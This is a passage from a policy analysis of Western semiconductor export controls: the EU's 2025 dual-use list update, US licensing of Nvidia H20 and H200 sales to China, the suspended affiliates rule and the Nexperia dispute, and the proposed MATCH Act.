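Separate national lists were especially awkward inside the EU, where most dual-use goods can move freely between member states. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden were among the countries with their own lists, which could differ in wording, legal form and coverage. A buyer refused by a company in one country might therefore have obtained a similar item through another country.

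The EU already had a common list, but the Commission had limited power to change it. Article 17(1) of the dual-use regulation allows changes that follow from commitments member states have accepted in the international regimes or under treaties. Wassenaar had made no decision on the blocked items. The Commission suggested using Article 17(1) anyway in its White Paper of January 2024, according to Akin Gump's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*.

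On 23 May 2025 the EU member states told the European Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. The Commission treated these commitments as sufficient even though the items were not on Wassenaar's own list. It adopted the new EU list on 8 September in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025). The European Parliament and the member states' governments then had two months to object, and the regulation took effect on 15 November.

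The additions cover quantum technology, equipment for making and testing chips, and advanced computing circuits, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that the Commission had not acted without international consensus since the invasion. Britain had already adopted some of these controls and scheduled similar entries for 16 December, according to Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025).

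The Commission's legal reasoning is inventive, because a promise that some members of a regime make to each other is not a decision of the regime. The new list also binds Cyprus, which belongs to the EU but not to Wassenaar. The method seems to require all 27 EU governments to agree. If so, the EU has avoided Russia's veto, but any member state could still block an update. The process was also not especially quick, since the new list took effect almost 22 months after the White Paper.

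### Who could leave, and what would happen

Outside the EU, a government that adopted one of these controls can repeal it without asking its partners. But members can remove an item from Wassenaar's common list only by consensus, so a government that stopped controlling a listed item would be breaking a political commitment. Quantum computers are not on the common list, so Wassenaar does not require a government to report that it has refused to allow the export of one.

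Even under Wassenaar, a government determined to sell an item could keep it on its control list and grant the licence, so the lack of a common list makes less difference in practice than it may seem. The partners mainly lose early warning and an agreed text to cite when they object.

CoCom's controls stayed in place after the committee ended, which suggests that controls can last for a while without a formal body. But companies had worked under most of those controls for years. Controls on quantum computers are much newer, and companies may have more reason to resist them if the market grows.

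Gaps between the lists are a more immediate problem, because companies can exploit them without any government changing its policy. When Japan decided in 2019 to require licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, Japanese companies responded by making the chemicals at their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis cited by Allen and Goldston. This was legal but defeated much of the purpose of the controls. A maker of quantum equipment could likewise move production to a country that does not control such equipment, unless its home government also stopped it from transferring the necessary know-how.

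Experts disagree about how serious the gaps are. Dekker, Lambert and Martin-Bariteau argue in *Enabling Quantum Technology Cooperation* that the G7 countries' quantum controls lack harmonisation. But the International Institute for Strategic Studies, in an analysis reported in The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026), calls the allied systems largely harmonised but legally separate. The American table of December 2024 supports both views, since every listed partner had matched the control on quantum computers but fewer than half had matched the control on their cooling systems. The EU's new list has probably narrowed the differences since then.

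It has also made the European part of the arrangement more durable. France, for instance, can no longer drop an item from the EU list by itself, although French officials still decide whether to license individual exports. The United States has made no comparable commitment. US law directs the government to seek a Wassenaar listing for the new items, but while Russia blocks that listing, the Commerce Department can lift its controls without breaking an international agreement.

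The partners therefore depend more on the United States keeping its controls than they would if the items were on Wassenaar's list. They also depend more on the United States than on each other, because the licence exception is useful only while the United States requires licences. If Washington stopped controlling quantum computers, its partners would no longer need the exception, and their companies would face American competitors that were free to sell to China. Some governments might keep their controls for their own security, but the exception would no longer give them a reason to.

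American interest in this kind of cooperation has already weakened. According to SIPRI, the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025 and sharply reduced its officials' contact with foreign governments. Such contact matters more when countries have to coordinate separate lists. Even so, the EU's member states accepted their new commitments in May, and the Commission adopted the list in September, after Washington had reversed its restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip. European support for these controls evidently did not depend on steady American encouragement. But the Commission had been preparing the change since January 2024, and the reversal concerned a different product, so these events do not show what Europe would do if the United States began selling China the items on the new list.

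### Proposals for a new regime

Some American researchers and former officials want a formal body that can act without Russia. Brockmann and Héau, in *The multilateral export control regimes*, report several calls in 2023 for a "fifth regime". Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce Department official, was among those who questioned whether the existing regimes were adequate. In *COCOM's daughter?*, he and Weinstein had already argued for a new one.

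A standing body of chip-producing states could include Taiwan, which is not a member of Wassenaar. It could coordinate controls on particular buyers and technical help as well as on listed machines. A new common list might give governments whose laws are tied to international lists a legal basis for controls that they lack when acting alone. Members of the body could also adopt a no-undercut rule, which Wassenaar lacks.

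The main objection to a club of chip producers is that it would look like an alliance against China, especially if Taiwan joined. Under its founding text, Wassenaar is not directed against any state or group of states. SIPRI argues that the regimes gain legitimacy from basing controls on shared security aims rather than on rivalry with one country, and many non-members use their lists. China and several developing countries already complain at the United Nations that the regimes unfairly restrict peaceful trade. The Netherlands and Japan avoided naming China in their 2023 controls, so they might be reluctant to join a body obviously aimed at it.

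The allies would still disagree in a new body with fewer members. If it decided by consensus, any chip-producing state could block a control that would hurt its companies. If it decided by majority, governments would have to let others restrict their exports. The Dutch and Japanese governments did not adopt the full range of American controls in 2023, and they seem to have little reason to give a new body the power to impose them.

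Changing Wassenaar's membership is also difficult, because Russia could probably block its own expulsion under the consensus rule. In January 2024 American and EU officials discussed whether to exclude Russia or continue without its involvement, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024). Matching national control lists have let the allies continue without Russia and without a formal break.

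SIPRI thinks the proposals' failure to win much support shows that the existing regimes still play a unique role. The proposals may also have struggled because the workaround's success has made a new body less urgent. SIPRI instead suggests reviewing China's stalled applications to join Wassenaar and two other regimes. It hopes a review would encourage China to bring its export controls closer to the common lists, but admits that a review would be very difficult at present. Under the current rules, membership would also give China a veto over new controls on the chipmaking tools it wants to buy.

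## The return of American AI chips to China, 2025 to 2026

In 2025, while the EU was preparing its new control list, the United States began letting Nvidia sell China AI chips it had previously barred. The Netherlands and Japan had restricted exports of chipmaking tools largely at Washington's request, and American officials now said openly that chips were part of a trade deal.

### The H20, April to August 2025

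Nvidia introduced the H20, its weaker chip for China, after the United States tightened its limits in 2023. The chip's fast memory suits it to inference, which means running trained AI models. On 9 April 2025 the government told the company that it needed a licence to sell the chip in China. The government's stated reason, which NVIDIA (2025) reported to investors, was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely.

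The restriction kept NVIDIA from shipping $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. The company also took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter. Martin associates costs like these with credibility, but the administration announced in mid-July that it would allow the sales after all.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained that the chips were "in the trade deals with the magnets", meaning the rare earth magnets whose export China had restricted. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, also described the H20 controls as a bargaining tool. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports a similar exchange that month, when the Commerce Department dropped licence requirements for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing magnet exports.

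Bessent's other explanation was that Huawei and other Chinese companies already made an equivalent chip. If so, the April restriction was probably pointless from the start, since Chinese chipmakers are unlikely to have caught up in three months. Allies therefore had reason to doubt either the original warning or the later reassurance.

In August the administration said it would take 15 per cent of the revenue from Chinese sales of the H20 and a comparable chip from AMD, Nvidia's American rival. The Congressional Research Service pointed to two possible legal obstacles. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a federal law bars the Commerce Department from charging fees for export licences. By the end of the month the government had not published a regulation on the payment, and Nvidia warned investors that such a demand could lead to lawsuits, according to Fortune (2025).

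Hardly any of the chips reached China. Washington began issuing licences in July, but Nvidia recorded no H20 sales to China in that quarter, as Fortune reported. Beijing then told Chinese companies to stop buying the chip, citing security concerns. About 700,000 H20s promised to Chinese customers sat idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. H20 sales in the following quarter were only about $50 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot*.

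### The H200 decision and its conditions

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained barred. That morning, federal prosecutors in Houston had publicised that they had disrupted an operation to smuggle H200s and similar chips, as the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* points out.

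The formal rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips, provided they were already on sale in the United States. The main conditions were:

- Shipments of each product to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
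- Exports could not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers.
- Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory had to check each shipment in the United States, though it could test a sample.

The chips had to go from Taiwan to the United States for testing before they could be shipped to China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) explains that this allowed the US government to collect its 25 per cent as an import tariff. A tariff may be easier to defend in court than a charge on exports. Shipments directly from Taiwan to China still faced a presumption of denial.

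The rule therefore loosened the controls substantially but did not end them. Washington could still refuse any application, and it continued to presume denial for Chinese-owned companies' data centres abroad.

### How many chips reached China

Chinese companies had reportedly ordered about 2 million H200s by January, twice as many as the rule was likely to allow. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* puts the cap at around 1 million, based on estimated American sales. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates it at about 890,000 for the H200 and AMD's chip together.

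Nvidia had hoped to deliver the first 40,000 to 80,000 H200 chips to China by mid-February 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). None had arrived by April. By May the United States had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had not formally approved the imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026). The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) reported the first shipments in August. They made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue that quarter.

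Chinese officials wanted some of the chips without becoming dependent on them. Tang and Tran describe reports that officials had made some approvals conditional on minimum purchases of Chinese chips. In July officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, but should prioritize Chinese chips for inference. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 in total.

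By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, and others had obtained small quantities through intermediaries. In the unofficial market, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000), about three times the price a year earlier. Chinese companies evidently still wanted far more H200s than Beijing would let in.

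Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter ending on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* notes that this figure covers the whole Hopper generation, not only the H200. Even if all the sales were H200s, that would be only $4,000 for each of the estimated 600,000 chips in the Hong Kong stockpile, far below any plausible price. Nvidia had therefore probably not yet counted most of the stockpile as sales, or the estimate, which came from two unnamed people, was too high.

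On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason. Jensen Huang, the leading advocate of these sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before and returned on 23 November. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* also reports that on 16 November the administration had moved to restrict chip sales to foreign data centres that planned to give Chinese companies remote access. Because the halt was Nvidia's decision, allies could not treat it as a restored American control.

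### The case for selling

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips, which would give Washington leverage, than for China to build its own. Lawfare describes this as the theory behind the policy. Huang argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. Supporters also expected Nvidia to take sales from Huawei, leaving Huawei with less money to develop better chips.

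The administration stressed that China would not get the best American products. ITIF (2025), a Washington technology think tank that partly supported the decision, noted that the H200 used a 2022 design and that Nvidia had already released a better generation. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said that controls should change with technology and that the sales would strengthen the American technology industry.

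Nvidia defended the H20 sales in July 2025, calling the criticism misguided and inconsistent with the administration's AI Action Plan, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* (2025). The plan promoted exports of American AI technology mainly to allies. It also called for denying adversaries advanced computing power and pressing allies to match American controls.

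Beijing's import restrictions weaken the argument about dependence. If Chinese officials can hold back chips that their own companies want, the sales give Washington little leverage. Their caution does suggest that they also thought dependence was a real danger. But Tang and Tran found no sign that the policy was changing China's effort to replace American chips. A senior figure in China's semiconductor association said in January 2026 that the country would import technology to catch up and eventually take the lead.

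### The case against

McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that 1 million H200s would add two and a half times as much computing power to China in 2026 as Chinese chips alone. In CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, he also argued that Huawei did not plan to make a chip as good as the H200 for at least two years. The H200 was a generation behind, but that mattered less if Chinese companies could connect many H200s to train advanced models.

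Former officials had made a similar argument about the H20 in a July 2025 letter. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), they expected the next generation of Chinese AI to depend on the chip because leading laboratories increasingly needed chips for inference. They also expected the Chinese military to use H20s that nominally civilian companies had bought.

The January rule relied on screening to prevent military use, but McGuire doubted that this could work. The most likely buyers included Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company, and the Commerce Department had few ways to prove that a certificate was false once the chips were in China. He also thought exporters would struggle to certify that Chinese orders would not affect American customers, because the memory used in AI chips was scarce. The conditions would offer little protection unless officials enforced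 them strictly, which would mean refusing most sales.

*The biggest fear in the AI race is not sending chips* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that some American AI executives worried more that companies such as Alibaba would use H200s to compete with them in other countries. The rule partly addressed this by keeping the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned data centres outside China. But Chinese companies that used H200s at home could still free up Chinese-made chips for use abroad.

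The critics reached their largest numbers by assuming that Beijing would let the chips in. By November 2026 it had admitted far fewer than 1 million, so the legal sales had helped Chinese AI much less than McGuire feared. Smuggling had probably helped it more than the legal sales had. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, cites a median estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's computing power.

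The administration had opened another route, apparently by accident. In May 2025 it stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule on global chip exports. Officials had incorporated older restrictions on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries into that rule. Feith, a former White House official, told the Senate that the subsidiaries could then apparently buy servers containing Blackwell chips without a licence. The Commerce Department issued guidance on 31 May 2026 to stop such purchases. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank critical of the sales, the gap had lasted more than a year.

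By late 2026, the licensed sales were still too small to have greatly reduced the value of the Dutch and Japanese tool controls. Smuggling and the subsidiary loophole may have reduced it more. If the licensed sales seriously harmed allied cooperation, they therefore probably did so by raising doubts about American intentions.

### Warnings about the allies

Within days of the H20 decision, Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies warned that bargaining with export controls would damage American credibility with the Dutch and Japanese, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Approvals of H20 Chips Seen as Hurting Export Control Talks*. Washington had asked both governments to match controls that it said were necessary for national security. They might now reply that the United States could start selling to China itself as soon as it got a better trade deal.

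Two senior House Democrats, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, similarly warned Lutnick in a letter on 27 July that allies might question American sincerity when Washington next asked them for controls (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). They also cited Kessler's statement to Congress in June that his department based its controls on security and foreign policy. Lutnick and Bessent had contradicted him a month later by linking the H20 to trade talks.

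These were predictions, and neither Kaushik nor the two lawmakers cited a Dutch or Japanese official who had said the reversal would affect their country's controls. The lawmakers were also political opponents of the administration. Still, the officials' own words supported the predictions' main premise. Previous administrations had refused to negotiate over controls they considered essential to national security. Finer, who was deputy national security adviser in the Biden administration, says in *Written Statement of Jon Finer* (2026) that that administration had rejected China's attempts to link such controls to trade disputes.

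Later testimony described disagreements with allies but did not trace them to the chip sales. Ball (2025) told a House hearing in November that the United States had struggled to bring allied controls on chipmaking tools into line with its own. Pottinger (2026) attacked the H200 decision and separately complained that Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell and service tools in ways that American companies could not. Finer urged Congress to keep the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan aligned, but did not say that any of them had changed course.

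By June 2026, Feith reported, the administration had held important negotiations with allies about tool controls, but these had not yet produced results. The chip sales may have contributed to this by damaging Washington's credibility. But the Dutch and Japanese had resisted the broader American controls since 2023, so the lack of progress could instead reflect their long-standing wish to keep their Chinese business.

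### What partners did, July 2025 to March 2026

The clearest evidence comes from Europe, where controls became somewhat tighter. The EU adopted its expanded control list about two months after the H20 reversal. The member states had committed to the list before the reversal, so its adoption alone is weak evidence of how they reacted, but they could have objected afterwards and did not. The Dutch continued to keep EUV machines out of China, which Feith called the clearest success of allied controls.

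Japan and South Korea showed that they still wanted to work with Washington on technology by signing the Pax Silica Declaration on 12 December 2025, four days after the H200 announcement. The declaration is an American-led statement on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the “Pax Silica Summit”* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2025) lists Australia, Israel, Singapore and Britain among the other participants in the signing.

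However, the declaration is weak evidence about export controls. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, describes it as a non-binding commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security. A government could sign it to attract investment or secure mineral supplies and still refuse new limits on its toolmakers. Preparations for the summit must also have begun before Trump's announcement on 8 December, and a late withdrawal would have been an unusually public protest.

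The Netherlands took part in the summit but did not sign. The EU and Canada also took part without signing, according to the South China Morning Post. Taiwan contributed as a guest. A Singapore-based academic told Fortune that a small founding group would make early coordination easier, and saw the Netherlands as part of an outer ring of contributors. It would therefore be wrong to read the missing Dutch signature as a protest against the chip sales.

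South Korea had its own grievance because the Commerce Department decided in September 2025 to end, from 31 December, an arrangement that let Samsung and SK Hynix send certain American goods to their factories in China without individual licences. Washington was tightening its rules for those factories while allowing Nvidia to sell to Chinese customers. But South Korea and Taiwan stood to gain from the H200 decision because their companies supplied the chips' memory and processors. Both governments therefore had less commercial reason to object than the Netherlands or Japan, whose toolmakers still faced restrictions.

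In their 2026 testimony, Finer, Pottinger and Feith did not name any government that had loosened its controls and given the chip sales as its reason. Such a case would have strengthened their argument for tougher American policy, so they would probably have mentioned one if they knew of it. But a partner could have quietly approved more licences or complained to Washington in private. Dutch criticism came later, in November 2026, during the dispute over the MATCH Act.

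The Netherlands and Japan also had a strong reason to keep their existing controls, whatever they thought of the H200 decision, because either country would have risked losing its exemption from the American foreign direct product rule by repealing them. A loss of American credibility would therefore be more likely to lead them to refuse new controls than to repeal existing ones. Feith's account of the stalled talks fits that pattern, but so does the allies' behaviour before July 2025.

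## The suspended affiliates rule and the Nexperia dispute

Between the H20 and H200 decisions, the United States introduced a much broader control, the affiliates rule of September 2025, and suspended it six weeks later as part of a truce with China. The rule extended American export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List. It covered Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. By the time Washington suspended the rule, the Dutch government had intervened in Nexperia, China had restricted the company's exports, and carmakers were short of chips.

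### Why the rule covered Nexperia

Until then, Entity List restrictions did not apply to a legally separate subsidiary unless Washington had listed it too, so a listed company could keep buying American technology through an unlisted subsidiary. Under the new rule, the restrictions automatically covered any company that was at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) later restated it. The National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* gives the example of two listed companies with stakes of 30 and 20 per cent, which together meet the threshold. The rule counted ownership, not control, so a listed company could run a business through board seats without bringing it under the rule.

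Nexperia began as part of the Dutch electronics company Philips. The Chinese company Wingtech acquired a majority stake in 2019, and the United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. The Brussels think tank Bruegel points out that an independent European subsidiary gave Wingtech a way to obtain advanced dual-use chips, which is the kind of gap the rule was meant to close. Nexperia called the new restrictions too broad. According to *Nexperia hit by expanded US restrictions* (van Gerven, 2025), they were due to apply to the company about two months after the announcement.

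Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers use in airbags, lighting and power systems. It produces most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, then ships them to Asia, where workers cut them into chips, package them and test them. More than 70 per cent of the chips go through China for this stage, so the company's European and Chinese factories depend on each other.

### American warnings and the Dutch order

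Nexperia approached the Dutch economics ministry in late 2023 for help in easing Western concerns about its ownership. Britain had already forced the company to sell a chip factory in Wales, and Germany had excluded it from subsidies. Nexperia and the ministry discussed management changes that could have shielded the company from American restrictions, but its chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, resisted them, according to *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (van Gerven, 2025).

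On 12 June 2025 American officials told the Dutch foreign ministry that it was "problematic" that Nexperia's Chinese owner was still in charge and "almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced". An Amsterdam court later quoted the minutes of the discussion, and DutchNews.nl's *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025) reproduces part of them. A fuller quotation published by the broadcaster KION adds that the replacement was necessary to qualify for an exemption.

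The Dutch government's timeline, published by the economics minister, Karremans (2025), in *Beantwoording verzoek over tijdslijn*, gives most of the dates below.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 September | The ministry received the first reports that Zhang was moving money, technology and know-how out of Nexperia |
| 25 September | The minister decided in principle to intervene |
| 29 September | The American affiliates rule took effect |
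| 30 September | The minister issued the order |
| 1–2 October | Several Nexperia directors went to court, which provisionally suspended Zhang |
| 4 October | China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites |
| 1 November | The White House announced terms of a truce with China, including renewed exports of Nexperia chips |
| 10 November | The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year |
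| 19 November | The minister suspended the order |

Karremans based the order on the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The order let him block decisions that might damage Nexperia's production, knowledge or continuity for up to a year, but it did not transfer ownership to the state. The court suspended Zhang and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an independent administrator. Some accounts wrongly attribute the court's measures to the government.

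### Did the American rule cause the Dutch order?

Karremans has consistently denied it. In a letter to parliament on 14 October (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025), he wrote that he had acted without instructions from any country and without consulting any. In written answers to the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2025), he added that earlier talks with the Americans had mainly concerned Dutch fears that the affiliates rule would harm Nexperia. He said he had intervened because Zhang was moving production, money and intellectual property to a foreign company he largely owned. There were also advanced plans to close or shrink Nexperia's European sites.

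The dates give this account some support. The ministry had discussed Nexperia's ownership for almost two years, and had known what the Americans wanted for three months, without using the 1952 law. It decided to act a week after the first reports about the transfers and four days before the American rule took effect. But the ministry already expected the rule, so the rule could still have been a motive. The timeline also comes from the minister whose conduct was in question.

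The court found separate grounds for concern about Zhang. *Nexperia*, a summary by the Dutch lawyer Hennis (2025), reports that Zhang had told Nexperia to order €200 million worth of products from a Chinese company in which he had a controlling interest, although Nexperia did not need them and could not use them. The court thought his conduct bordered on recklessness, according to GPS Daily's *Chipmaker Nexperia says banned from exporting from China*.

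The American rule nevertheless influenced events in at least two ways. Hennis reports that the court cited the danger American restrictions posed to the business as one reason for suspending Zhang without first hearing him. In February 2026 the court also found indications that Zhang had changed the company's strategy "under the threat of upcoming sanctions", according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*. If the court is right, the prospect of the American rule helped cause the behaviour that Karremans gave as his reason for acting.

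The European Council on Foreign Relations paper *When the chips are down* describes American pressure on the Dutch government as likely, given the earlier pressure over ASML. The quoted minutes show that American officials wanted Zhang replaced as chief executive, but not that they asked for the Dutch order, which left him in his job. The affiliates rule was probably an important background cause, while the reports of September 2025 explain why the minister acted when he did.

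### From shortages to the truce

China's 4 October measure was formally a licence requirement, although many reports called it a ban. Slow and uncertain licensing left customers without chips. Morningstar's *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* reports that Honda cut production at a plant in Canada. Volvo and Volkswagen warned that factories might have to close.

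Karremans accepted that his order had partly prompted China's action. Tan (2026), in *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination*, thinks the American rule was the likely cause. China claimed that the Netherlands had acted under American pressure, so it may have seen little difference between the Dutch order and the American rule.

At the end of October, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year truce. The United States would suspend the affiliates rule and reduce tariffs, while China would suspend its restrictions on rare earth exports and let Nexperia's chips leave the country. The law firm ArentFox Schiff (2025) noted that Treasury Secretary Bessent announced the rule's suspension in a television interview before the responsible agency had published anything. According to the timetable van Gerven reported, the American restrictions never took effect for Nexperia,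 and the shortages came from China's response.

China began exempting Nexperia chips for civilian uses but still wanted the Dutch order revoked, according to the BBC's *Battle over Chinese chip maker rocks global car industry*. Karremans suspended the order on 19 November. In a second letter to parliament, he explained that China now appeared to be granting export licences and that a suspension would help the talks. He also relied on the court's measures to protect the company and required Nexperia to keep reporting any transfers of equipment or know-how between its sites. He did not give the end of the American rule as a reason.

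### What the suspension meant for the Netherlands

Tan warns that allies who are harmed by American decisions without being consulted will eventually stop cooperating. But most of the harm in this case came from introducing the rule. Suspending it removed a threat to a Dutch company, and the deal with China helped restart chip shipments. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) states that the Netherlands had been trying to secure an exemption for Nexperia. It therefore had little reason to regret the suspension.

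The suspension may still make partners less willing to meet American conditions in future. American officials had said that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to qualify for an exemption. Six weeks after the rule took effect, every company it covered got relief, including those that had changed nothing. A government facing a similar demand now has a reason to wait, because Washington may trade the rule away before it does much harm.

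The truce also put the Netherlands in an awkward position. The Dutch had discussed possible solutions with Washington and Beijing, but Karremans told parliament that his officials were still checking reports of what the two had agreed about Nexperia. The Netherlands apparently had little say in the final terms, even though they concerned a company based in Nijmegen. After the truce, it still had to deal with Chinese demands over the order and the court case.

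Tan blames the damage on the rule's sudden introduction, but also acknowledges that the Dutch had advance notice. The larger problem was that the US and Dutch governments had no joint plan for Chinese retaliation. Tan suggests that the United States and its allies could have threatened to restrict exports of machine tools or aircraft components if China withheld the chips. That might have deterred Beijing, although governments whose own carmakers were running out of chips could have struggled to make the threat believable.

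The Dutch did not coordinate their order in advance either. They told Britain, Germany, the United States and China about it on the day they issued it. During a debate in December, a member of the Tweede Kamer criticised Karremans's intervention as messy and asked whether he had properly anticipated China's reaction. According to Karremans, European partners supported the government afterwards despite their worries about the shortages.

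The Dutch government's public conclusions were mainly about supply. It wanted a stronger European chip industry and less dependence on risky foreign suppliers. Karremans also told parliament that governments should target export controls as precisely as possible at the spread of dangerous technology and not impose them without clear security grounds. He was criticising China, but the same principle would count against an American security rule that Washington was willing to trade for rare earths.

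The Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips criticised the United States more directly, contrasting the treatment of Nexperia, a maker of electronic "nuts and bolts", with Washington's willingness to let American companies sell China advanced AI chips in return for a share of the revenue. Bruegel instead treated the dispute as a warning about Chinese investment in Europe. On that view, the Netherlands' mistake was to let a Chinese company buy an important chipmaker, and more reliable American policy would have solved only part of the problem.

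The Netherlands kept its own controls on chipmaking tools throughout. This makes the dispute weak evidence that an American reversal leads an ally to loosen its controls. The dispute does give the Dutch a stronger reason to distrust American rules they had no part in designing.

### The rule and the company in late 2026

The American suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. On 23 September, Bessent announced that the truce would continue until 10 January 2027, but he did not explicitly confirm that the extension covered the affiliates rule. The National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the several weeks of uncertainty that followed for companies. On 5 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the suspension to 10 January as well. It gave no substantive reason and did not say whether it would change the rule,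 according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

Nexperia was still divided. After the court intervened in October 2025, the company's Chinese subsidiary had declared itself independent, and the European headquarters had stopped sending it wafers, citing unpaid bills. By March 2026 the Chinese business had begun making chips from its own supply of wafers.

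The two sides were also suing each other. In January Wingtech sought arbitration against the Netherlands for up to $8 billion, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*. In May a Chinese court accepted its claim for about €1 billion against Nexperia and three of its managers. Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership* (2026) reports that Wingtech wanted the defendants to reverse the Dutch measures, or else to have Nexperia's operating company handed over free of charge. In November Nexperia sued in the Netherlands, seeking an estimated $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and its former Chinese operations. Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports the suit and says a Dutch court granted Nexperia an injunction protecting its intellectual property in the EU.

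The court had ordered a full investigation of Nexperia in February and kept Zhang suspended. Wingtech had lost control of the company, but the court stressed that the Chinese firm still owned the shares placed under the administrator. Since the affiliates rule depends on ownership rather than control, it would probably cover Nexperia again if the rule's suspension ended in January 2027, unless Washington granted the exemption the Dutch had been seeking since 2025.

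## Allied resistance to the MATCH Act, 2026

In April 2026 members of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. The bill would give allies that make chipmaking tools a deadline for matching American controls on sales to China. If they missed it, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies. The affiliates rule had already threatened one Dutch chipmaker, and the new bill threatened ASML, Europe's most valuable company. By early December the bill was close to becoming law, despite open opposition from the Dutch government and several of its EU partners.

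### What allies would have to match

Senators introduced the stricter version on 13 April. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would bar some tools from going anywhere in China except existing foreign-owned factories, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix. These tools include all immersion DUV machines, certain etching and deposition tools, and everything that already needs an American licence for China. Officials would add other tools if China and the other countries of concern could not make enough comparable ones to meet 75 per cent of their own demand.

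Under the MATCH Act, some Chinese companies would lose access to nearly all foreign equipment. Allies would have to withhold almost all products linked to American technology from Chinese toolmakers, Chinese-owned factories that make advanced chips, and every facility of the chipmakers Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong, YMTC and CXMT. The sponsors named whole companies because they hoped to stop them from buying equipment for older factories and then moving the equipment to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

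The bill also covers servicing, which it defines broadly enough to include repairs, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls the allies' looser servicing rules a major gap in the existing controls.

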